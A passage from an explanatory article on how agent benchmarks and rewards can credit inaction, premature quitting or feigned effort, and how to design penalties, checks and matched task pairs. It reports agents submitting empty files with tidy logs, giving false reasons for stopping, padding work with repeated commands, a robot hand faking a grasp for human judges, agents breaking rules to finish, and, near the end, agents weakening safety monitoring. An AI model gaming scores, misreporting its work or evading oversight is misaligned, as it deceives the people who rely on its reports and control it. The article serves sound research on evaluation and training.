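Training would therefore make idleness slightly more likely. If the agent handled 25% of the other tasks correctly instead of 20%, the average would fall just below zero. With the retail mix, where only 6% of tasks need no change, the average would be −0.164 even at 20%. The best policy is still to do nothing only on the tasks that need no change, but training can fail to find such a policy, as it did with the trivia model that stopped answering easy questions.

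### Credit for an empty file

Some scoring rules give an agent credit for a well-formatted submission without checking that its contents are correct. In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable simulated service, removes duplicates, and submits the records with a log of its work. The original scoring program checked the format and the agent's own report but never compared the records with the true ones.

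Zhang and colleagues, who work on this benchmark, submitted an empty file with a well-kept log, and it scored 0.648 out of 1. The correct records and a set of invented ones both scored 0.987.

Real models also benefited from the original scoring rules. On one task where each model controlled the whole process, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.523 under those rules and 0 against the true records. It could download records in an easier version of the setup, but it failed to hand them in when it had to do everything itself. This failure looks more like inability than a learned strategy, but training on the original score would have rewarded it.

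### Tasks that nobody can do

Benchmarks have good reason to include impossible tasks, because real users sometimes ask for things that can't be done, and an agent should tell them so instead of inventing a result. WebArena, which tests agents on simulated websites, has tasks whose correct answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the language model judging these tasks accepted an empty reply, so an agent could get credit without noticing that the task was impossible. Together, this flaw and WebArena's tolerance of irrelevant extra text in answers inflated agents' scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

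Even if the judge requires an explicit statement that the task is impossible, the scoring can encourage a weak agent to give up. Suppose an agent thinks a task is impossible with probability q and would succeed with probability p if it is possible. Declaring it impossible earns q on average, and trying earns (1 − q)p. The agent scores more by giving up when

q > p / (1 + p)

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time should give up only when q, the probability that the task is impossible, is above 47%. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the threshold is 17%, so it should declare a task impossible even if it is 80% sure the task can be done. The rule treats a wrong declaration as no worse than a failed attempt. That may suit a user who wants to avoid botched work, but it makes the weak agent look better at recognising impossible tasks than it is.

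Other tasks become impossible by accident. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and some of its tasks use live websites. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 problems in its Chrome section no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered the measured performance of UI-TARS, a leading open-source agent, by 28 percentage points. Some of the automatic checks relied on page elements that had changed, so an agent could fail after doing everything right. An agent that stopped and correctly reported a missing page would also fail, and its result would look the same as if it had given up.

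Outright refusal of possible tasks is now rare in at least one benchmark. In MultiVerse, Yang and colleagues recorded a working solution for every task, and agents solved 394 of the 396 tasks in their experiments at least once. Their breakdown of failures implies that agents wrongly refused in about 0.5% of the 71,280 attempts. That figure includes requests blocked by the model providers' content filters. It excludes attempts in which agents gave up looking but reported that they had finished.

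### A command for giving up

Offering an agent a way to quit can make it quit too early. The AppWorld benchmark simulates everyday phone and computer apps, which the agent operates by writing code. Its official instructions describe a command that ends the task and marks it as failed.

In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, with these instructions on 417 tasks. The model put the command to declare failure in conditional branches of its programs, to run if, say, the first search found nothing. Some programs reached such a branch and ended the task before doing any substantial work. The researchers estimate that the model lost about 1% of the tasks this way, or roughly four per run.

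With their own instructions and software, which left out the "fail" command, the same model's success rate was 67.5%, compared with 48.2% for the official version. Most of that gap came not from the command but from the official instructions, which didn't explain clearly when to submit an answer. In 14.9% of tasks, the agent did the work correctly but failed because it submitted an answer nobody had asked for. No run removed only the "fail" command, so the 1% remains an estimate.

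The prompt caused this, since the model was the same in both cases. The programming format probably made it worse, because the model decided to quit on an obstacle before seeing it. Without the command, an agent also has no simple way to report a task that really is impossible.

A limit on requests can have a similar effect. In one version of ComtradeBench, the agent could retry a failed download or skip the page. With no limit on requests, three models never skipped a page in 120 episodes. Zhang and colleagues then allowed eight requests for five pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped seven times in 20 episodes, although it was never in danger of running out of requests, and retrieved 77% of the records. Llama skipped once and retrieved 82%.

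But skipping helped when requests became scarce. In another test, the researchers allowed ten requests and cut the limit partway through. Claude never ran out, while Llama ran out in two of 20 episodes. The samples are small, but they show why a count of skipped steps can't by itself distinguish giving up from sensible caution.

### What a timeout shows

A timeout shows only that the agent did not finish within the limit. It may have been stalling, repeating itself or making slow but useful progress, or the task may have been impossible for any agent to finish in that time.

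One ComtradeBench task required 750 records in a single submission. At about 54 tokens per record, a full answer needed about 40,000 tokens, but the models could write only 6,000 or 12,000, enough for at most about 15% or 30% of the records. None of the six models tested scored above 0.13 out of 1, and Zhang and colleagues left the task out of their main results.

Yang and colleagues found that in AppWorld's code, a failure at the model provider can use up the agent's steps, and the benchmark then scores the attempt as usual.

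A benchmark can count unfinished attempts as failures or leave them unscored. The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this example with 100 tasks:

| Agent | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Score if unfinished attempts fail | Score if they don't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 24 | 20 | 56% | 70% |
| B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45% | 90% |

Agent B solves fewer tasks but looks much better if unfinished attempts don't count. Leaving them out has the same weakness as masking in training, because an agent can avoid being marked wrong by never answering. Counting them as failures removes this advantage, but it treats a slow agent and a stalled one alike.

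MultiVerse uses both rules for different events. An agent that uses all of its 320 model calls fails the task. The limit is generous, since the longest recorded solution needs 89 tool calls and only 94 attempts reached the limit. If a fault in the surrounding systems ends an attempt, Yang and colleagues rerun the attempt instead of scoring it. They treat a turn that blocks for two hours as such a fault.

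The rule about blocked turns is safe as long as the agent can't cause the blockage. In a benchmark that allowed any command, an agent could run a long "sleep" command and turn a likely failure into an attempt that doesn't count.

### Loops that look like work

A looping agent can appear active because every step is a real search or request. Li and colleagues tested Letta, an agent with a searchable memory, on 1,284 tasks that simulate a student's academic year. With all but one of the prompts they tried, the agent reached a task that had no description and searched for one endlessly. To finish one set of runs, they had to move the agent to the next task whenever it spent too many rounds on the same one.

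The agent in those runs generally searched more than the one with the prompt that worked. Its runs cost about $94 each, compared with $45, and it passed 72.8% of tasks, compared with 71.0%. The difference was larger on tasks that depended on information from much earlier, where it passed 66.6%, compared with 61.5%. A high number of searches is therefore weak evidence of a loop.

Zhang and colleagues found a clearer sign of a loop in 30 runs of GPT-4o on a ComtradeBench task. Each run began with a request for page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. In 14 runs, the model tried page 1 after three or four rejections and went on to solve the task. In the other 16, it repeated the same request four to nine times, then submitted a file with no data and reported in its log that it could not fetch any.

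These groups differed in whether the model ever changed its request. The number of failed requests alone would not reliably separate them, because both began with several rejections. An automatic penalty for a third identical command, like the one in *Lean4AgenticRL*, would probably have applied to many of the successful runs too.

The error message partly explains the repetition, since it carried the same "retry" flag as a temporary fault and trying again was reasonable at first. Nothing in the runs suggests that training had rewarded this loop, but the original scoring rules would have given the empty file partial credit.

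### Agents told how long to work

An agent that can control its own running time could use a long allowance well or just wait for it to end. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. They removed the usual time limits and told each agent to work for a "full" period of between one minute and 60 hours. Each agent attempted every task three times, with a different period each time. A timer outside the agent's workspace recorded how long each attempt took.

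| Agent | Within 5% of the requested time | Stopped too early | Ran too long | Increase in running time when the request grew 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It ran too long on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It responded more to the requested time on open-ended tasks. Stopping early is sensible if no work remains, but on one optimisation problem Fable stopped after 61 minutes when asked for 150, even though further work could still have improved the result.

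The difference came mainly from the models. When the researchers swapped the harnesses on a smaller set of tasks, Astra finished on time in 27% of runs in Claude Code, and Fable did so in 1% of runs in Codex.

Astra's better timekeeping did not always mean more work. In 14 (9%) of 158 runs that the researchers could classify, the agent ran an explicit sleep command after it appeared to have finished. If it really had finished, sleeping only tied up the machine, but if it was mistaken, it wasted time it could have used to find the error. A benchmark that rewarded agents only for matching the requested time would give full credit in both cases.

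AgentTime also had a hidden cutoff at twice the longest period requested for each task. It kept the 41 runs that reached this cutoff in its results, but recorded them separately from runs that the agent chose to end. The separation matters because a run that was cut off doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

### Checking a benchmark for inaction

The simplest check is to test an agent that does nothing. In MultiVerse, an agent that gave one uninformative reply and used no tools solved none of 397 tasks. All but seven of the tasks in the final set require a change to the simulated services, and a separate judge checks the answers to requests for information. Yang and colleagues compared six benchmarks against a checklist from Zhu and colleagues, and only MultiVerse reported a trivial baseline.

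Testing one idle agent is not enough, however. In ComtradeBench, a model that never submitted anything scored 0 under the original rules, but an empty file scored 0.648, so a baseline that submitted nothing would have missed the flaw. Developers should also test agents that submit an empty result or declare every task impossible. On τ-bench, an agent that pasted the whole database into its reply would pass a further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks.

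A benchmark should also report how attempts ended, with separate counts for timeouts, early stops and wrong results. MultiVerse's failures break down as follows:

| How the failed attempt ended | Tasks with no user to ask | Tasks that need information from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Malformed response | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Ran out of model calls | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Exceeded an input or output limit | 0.1% | 0.2% |
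| Finished, but with a wrong result | 98.3% | 97.1% |

Timeouts caused almost none of these failures, but the last row may include early stops. The researchers examined 50 failed attempts at tasks where the agent had no user to ask, and found that in 48% the agent never found the information it needed. That category includes both searching in the wrong place and stopping the search too soon. A benchmark would have to count these separately to measure learned inaction.

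Another check is to rerun unfinished attempts with a larger budget. If an agent then succeeds, the original limit may have been too tight, but the success can also be due to chance. In MultiVerse, repeating an attempt with the same model, task and harness changed the outcome about 22% of the time, so some failed attempts would succeed on a second try with no extra budget.

A fair test therefore compares reruns with the larger budget to reruns with the original one. If 100 attempts time out, and 30 of them succeed when rerun with twice the time but 20 succeed when rerun with the same time, the extra time explains only about ten of the successes. The comparison also requires an agent that uses the extra time. If the agent stops on its own well before the limit, as Fable often did, a larger budget will probably change little, and the developer has to check what the agent left undone.

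## Designing rewards that charge for delay and allow caution

Punishing inaction too heavily trains an agent to continue when it should stop. A good reward must therefore rank success and justified stops highest, with honest failed attempts below them. Needless inaction should earn less than a competent attempt earns on average, though it can earn more than a failed attempt.

### How large the penalty for failure should be

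Suppose an agent can solve 90% of its tasks in principle and should decline the other 10%, perhaps because they are impossible. It succeeds on 45% of the solvable tasks it tries. A success or a justified stop earns 1, a needless stop earns 0, and any other attempt loses c. An agent that attempts everything succeeds on 40.5% of its tasks and fails on 59.5%, so its average score is

0.405 − 0.595c

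| Policy | Failure costs 1 | Failure costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt everything | −0.19 | +0.29 |
| Decline everything | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Decline only the tasks it should decline | +0.01 | +0.41 |

When the penalty for failure is 1, an attempt at even a solvable task loses 0.10 on average, so declining every task scores higher than declining only the unsolvable ones. When the penalty is 0.2, the policy the designer wants scores highest. Attempting everything and declining everything score the same when the penalty is about 0.51.

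These figures depend on the agent's skill. If it solved 80% of the solvable tasks, attempting one would earn an average reward of 0.6 even with a penalty of 1 for failure. A designer could therefore raise the penalty as the agent improves.

### When failure does damage

A penalty of 0.2 suits a failure that leaves everything as it was, but it is too small for one that does lasting harm. Suppose an agent tidying a customer database has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of permanently deleting records, which is as bad as losing 50 successes. With the flat penalty, an attempt scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.88, so training favours it, even though the principal's average result is 0.9 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1.

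Raising the penalty to 50 for every failure would fix this task and spoil the rest, because the agent would then attempt a harmless task only if it was more than 98% sure of success. The reward needs a separate charge:

reward = result of the task − damage done

Designers can often detect damage more reliably than they can measure progress. A program can detect a command that drops a database, but it can't easily measure whether an hour of investigation has brought an agent closer to a solution. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a training method based on this difference, which checks every action against fixed rules. The agent loses reward for a forbidden action, such as changing a file before reading it, and gains reward for a required one. It also gains reward for completing the task.

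On administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on results solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. With the added rules, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high. On a terminal benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the added rules committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model trained on results alone. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of about 4, so it had not become safer by doing less. But both models solved only about a tenth of the benchmark's tasks, and a capable agent might respond differently.

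When Li and Shi kept a penalty but removed the reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. Ordinary training can come close to this condition when every attempt at a task fails. Suppose four failed attempts break 0, 1, 2 and 3 rules, and each violation reduces the reward by 0.1. Because all four failed, only the violations affect their advantages, which are +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The attempt that broke no rules gets the highest advantage, and the easiest way for an agent to avoid violations is to do nothing.

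The reward for required actions counters this, because an idle agent can't earn it. Li and Shi also started training with a few scripted examples of good behaviour, since a reward has no effect on actions the agent never tries. Without these two additions, agents did not reliably learn to both succeed and follow the rules.

### A cost per step

The plainest charge for delay is a fixed cost k for each of an attempt's T steps:

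reward = result of the task − k · T

If the penalty for failure is 0.2, success is worth 1.2 more than failure. With a step penalty of k = 0.01, one more step is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The step penalty also discourages long attempts that are unlikely to succeed. An agent that needs another 50 steps for a 30% chance of success would gain 0.36 on average but lose 0.5 in step penalties, so it does better to give up.

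One remedy is to charge only successful attempts, and only up to a limit. *RetroAgent* trains a language model to plan chemical syntheses by working backwards from a target molecule to available ingredients. *RetroAgent* (2026) gives these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Complete route found | 1, minus deductions |
| No complete route | −1 |
| No valid tool call at any point | −1.5 |

The first 20 calls to the chemistry model carry no penalty. Each further call deducts 0.02 from the reward, up to a total of 0.3, so a route that takes 30 calls earns 0.8. Routes with many reaction steps incur a similar deduction, and malformed calls incur small ones. A failed search scores −1 whether it was long or short, so the agent can't reduce its loss by quitting early.

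An agent can avoid the extra penalty for doing nothing by making just one valid call. This reward also gives no credit for correctly reporting that a molecule has no route. It suits a set of tasks that an agent should always attempt, but not one in which stopping is sometimes justified.

Another option is to multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the agent takes more turns, as in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026). Wrong answers always earn 0. The factor never falls below a set minimum, so a correct answer still earns some reward on the last turn.

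A multiplier can still make an agent answer too soon. Suppose the multiplier is 0.9 now and 0.8 after another turn, and the agent has a 60% chance of being right. Another turn increases the expected reward only if it raises that chance above 67.5%.

A designer can instead withhold reinforcement from steps that were clearly unnecessary. *BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching. When a correct attempt is longer than the average correct attempt at the same question, the method returns to just before the final steps and has the model redo them. If the new ending reaches a correct answer in fewer steps, the method counts the extra step as redundant and masks it.

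Removing this check lowered the average score on three sets of questions slightly, from 54.6 to 53.7. The check had a clearer effect on length. When the researchers raised the limit to eight interactions, it prevented the rapid growth in searches that occurred without it. However, the method covers only successful attempts, and a lucky guess can make a useful check look redundant.

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a direct penalty on unproductive steps by comparing two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same games, one with the penalty and one without. The penalised copy revisited fewer places, learned something new from a larger share of its attempts to gather information, and finished in fewer actions. Of the games that only one copy won, the penalised copy won far more. Even its failed games contained less repetition.

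This seems to conflict with advice from Li and Shi, who warn against penalising a lack of progress because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. The penalised copy did not learn to do this, perhaps because it was also rewarded for winning, which it could not do by standing still. But each reward was tested in only one run, and the result might have been different in a harder game that the model rarely won.

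Designers can also shorten early attempts instead of penalizing delay. *Long-MDR* allowed its research agent 25 turns at first, then 50, then 75. A separate run that allowed 75 turns from the start performed about the same early on as the run that started with 25.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Small rewards for progress can help a beginner through the period when nearly every attempt fails. They can also create loops like the boat's. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward that avoids such loops. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising it is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

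γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent gains this reward by moving to a better state and loses it by moving back.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the idea with a bicycle on a short path. Each move along the path gives a reward of −1, the final move to the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the rider can gain 1 each time it goes forward and back, forever. In a 1998 experiment, an agent with a similar reward rode in circles around its starting point.

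Now suppose the four positions on the path have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 in total, as it did before the designer added anything.

The method works because the potentials cancel. Over an episode of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting state and s_T the final one. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That amount is the same for every policy, so a policy that was better than another before shaping is still better afterwards. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy come out best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

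If a coding agent's potential is the share of tests its code passes, an agent that gives up with half the tests passing keeps a reward of 0.5 unless the designer sets the potential to 0 when the attempt ends. *HarnessMDP* (2026) restates the theorem for language-model agents and includes the condition that the potential is 0 at the end. Its experiments use a potential of 0 everywhere, so they don't test whether shaping helps.

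Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even when that policy is to do nothing, so it can't stop the boat from circling or make a pedestrian walk if standing still is optimal. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common learning algorithms, an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates of future reward include the potentials. Shaping therefore changes where learning starts, which can help an agent that has given up too early but not one whose reward favours giving up.

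Potential-based shaping has no effect in the simplest group-based methods for training language models, where every token shares the total reward of its attempt. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so shaping changes their totals by the same −Φ(s₀), which cancels when the method subtracts the group average. Shaping has an effect only if training credits each step separately.

Li and Shi do reward separate steps. In their experiments on mathematical proofs, a model received a small reward each time a proof checker confirmed that fewer goals remained. As they describe it, a failed attempt keeps these rewards, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover their method. But the checker verifies every step, which makes progress hard to fake. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 when only complete proofs earned a reward.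 The same idea didn't help in software repair because no attempt made partial progress.

### A price on questions

A discount can serve as a price on questions. The agent in *CaRT* (2025) gathers information about a patient one question at a time and decides when to stop. A separate model then makes the diagnosis. If the agent stops at step t, it earns

γᵗ · r

where r is the reward for the diagnosis. At γ = 0.95, another question pays only if it raises the expected reward by more than about 5% of its current value. An agent that expects the diagnosis to be right 60% of the time should ask if the answer would raise this to 65%, but not if it would raise it to 62%.

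The penalty from discounting grows with the agent's current accuracy, whereas a fixed penalty per question stays the same. To be worth asking, a question has to raise accuracy by only about half a percentage point when accuracy is 10%, but by almost five points when it is 90%. That encourages a poorly informed agent to keep asking, but the penalty doesn't reflect how much work each question gives the user. The reward must also never be negative, because discounting would shrink a delayed negative reward and so give an agent that expected to be wrong a reason to keep asking.

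### Penalties for idling and empty commands

An agent that gives up after one search shouldn't look as good as one that searched properly and failed. *Long-MDR* tries to separate them with a penalty of 0.1 for an unsuccessful attempt with fewer than three tool calls. Leaving aside a rule about the format of tool calls, the full reward is

max(0, a + bonus − penalties)

where a is another model's score for the answer, from 0 to 1.

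The minimum of 0 removes much of the penalty's effect, because a completely wrong answer scores 0 whether the agent searched once or fifty times. Idling lowers the reward for a partly right answer, for example from 0.4 to 0.3, but the penalty doesn't affect an agent that gives up with nothing, which is the clearest case of idling. An agent can also avoid the penalty by making three pointless searches.

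The main experiments don't test this penalty by itself, and idling may not have been the agent's main problem. At every point that *Long-MDR* plots, the wrong attempts used more tool calls on average than the right ones.

*Lean4AgenticRL* compares training with and without its automatic checks for empty commands. After 30 training steps with the checks, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 56.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Without the checks, it solved 49.4% and made 18.7% more tool calls.

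The empty commands came from another part of the reward. The agent could earn extra reward for each stage it completed, and a language model judged some of those stages. One requirement was to make repeated attempts at a fix, which the agent could appear to meet by running the same test several times. Without the checks, the agent repeated commands 66.8% more often than the original model, but it almost never repeated them when the checks were in place.

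The penalty for an empty command depends on how the attempt ends. A useful step in a completed stage of a successful attempt earns 1.5, while an empty command there earns −1. In a failed attempt, an empty command reduces the reward by at most an extra 0.2. The checks therefore mainly stop the agent from padding successful attempts with empty commands. They have little effect on an agent that is going to fail anyway, so they can't replace a penalty for giving up.

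### Checking the reason for stopping

If every stop earned 1, an agent could get the full reward by claiming that each task was impossible. The reward should therefore depend on whether the agent's stated reason for stopping is true. When an agent says a file is missing or it lacks permission, a program can check. Liang and colleagues applied the same principle to unanswerable questions.

The check has to be stricter for a weaker agent. In the example at the start of this section, where the penalty for failure is 0.2, an attempt at a solvable task earns 0.34 on average. A false excuse earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise, so false excuses earn more than attempts on average if the checker accepts more than 34% of them. For an agent that solves only 20% of solvable tasks, an attempt earns 0.04 on average, so the checker has to reject more than 96% of false excuses.

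Designers can make an agent's explanation of an obstacle easier to check by creating the obstacle themselves. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), several agents first attempt a task, and the researchers then remove the tools used in every successful run. A checker given the list of removed tools can compare it with the agent's explanation.

This method can fail if an agent finds a route that none of the earlier agents used. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) check for this in *HERA* by having a model look for other ways to complete a task before they accept a change meant to make it impossible.

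Checking for a missing tool or file can't verify some justified stops. When an agent declines an action because it would be harmful, someone has to judge the harm. A grader can score the quality of the whole response, as in OpenAI's safe completions.

### Why tasks should come in matched pairs

An agent can earn credit for stopping without learning when to stop. If most of the impossible tasks in training mention passwords, it may learn to decline anything that mentions a password. Pairing each impossible task with a possible one prevents this. Both tasks use the same request, but the agent can complete only one, so it has to look at its surroundings to tell them apart.

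Scoring the two tasks together also exposes blanket policies, as XSTest's paired prompts do for refusals. An agent that always stops or always acts fails at least one task in every pair. An agent that stops at random half the time succeeds, on average, on at most a quarter of the pairs.

Luo and colleagues built 60 such pairs and tested GPT-5.6 Luna on them. They then tried two ways of making it better at stopping.

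| Version | Stopped when it should | Completed the possible task | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 61.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| With an instruction to abstain when necessary | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| With an improved harness | 83.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |

The instruction produced four more correct stops and three fewer completed tasks, so it mostly made the agent more cautious without improving its judgment. A test of only impossible tasks would have shown a clear improvement.

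The improved harness helped with both kinds of task. Luo and colleagues developed it with an automated system that analyzed the agent's failures, revised the harness, and created new pairs to target the remaining weaknesses. One revision makes the agent distinguish problems it can recover from, such as an uncertain search result, from problems that justify stopping. Another makes it check permissions and privacy limits. With a simpler procedure, which created new pairs only from the original agent's failures, the agent got both halves right slightly more often (73.3%, a difference of two pairs).

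The same harness raised the rate of correct stops in 19 other models by an average of 15.3 percentage points, but it roughly doubled the typical cost of a run for the 14 models with cost data. The experiment involved no retraining, so it is good evidence for testing agents on matched pairs but only indirect evidence for training on them.

Matched pairs also change what a reward encourages, because half of the tasks are now impossible. With the same skill and the same failure cost of 0.2 as before, the average scores are:

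| Policy | Needless stop earns 0 | Needless stop earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | +0.50 | 0 |
| Attempt everything | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Stop only when the task is impossible | +0.67 | +0.67 |

If needless stops carry no penalty, declining every task now scores far better than attempting every task, and an agent that can't yet tell which tasks are impossible may learn to decline them all. With a penalty of 1 for each needless stop, the two policies score nearly the same, so the agent can improve its score substantially only by learning which tasks to decline. The designer could also keep the penalty at 0 and include fewer impossible tasks.

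### Agents that stop too late or finish too soon

Any penalty for delay risks making an agent hurry. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to name the finance minister of the Indian state with the highest revenue and had found a former minister. In one continuation it gave that name and was wrong. In another it searched once more, for the "current" minister, and reached the dataset's answer. A penalty per search would have favoured the first continuation until the agent learned that the extra search was worth the penalty.

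Rewards for visible effort cause a different problem, because an agent can imitate progress. The repeated test commands in *Lean4AgenticRL* are one example. Krakovna and colleagues describe another, in which people judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it was holding the object. Rewarding intermediate steps is safer when a program can verify them, as with a completed part of a proof.

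Many current agents keep going when they should stop. With the basic harness, the 20 models that Luo and colleagues tested stopped correctly on 6.7% to 81.7% of the impossible tasks, with a median of 53.3%. The researchers designed those tasks to be difficult, so agents probably stop correctly more often in everyday use. Training on results alone can make the problem worse, because breaking a rule is often the quickest way to finish. Li and Shi give the example of a telephone agent that keeps calling someone who has asked it not to.

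In October 2026, OpenAI said that over-persistence might explain why some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published the month before, requires a model in such cases to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

To put that rule into a reward, a designer has to make a success that broke the rules score lower than an honest failure. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores -0.2, and breaking a rule raises the agent's chance of success from 45% to 90%. Breaking the rule then adds 0.54 to the agent's average score. If the designer detects every violation, any penalty above 0.54 makes following the rule score higher on average. If monitoring catches only one violation in ten, the penalty has to be above 5.4, and even that may be too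 small if the agent can weaken the monitoring.
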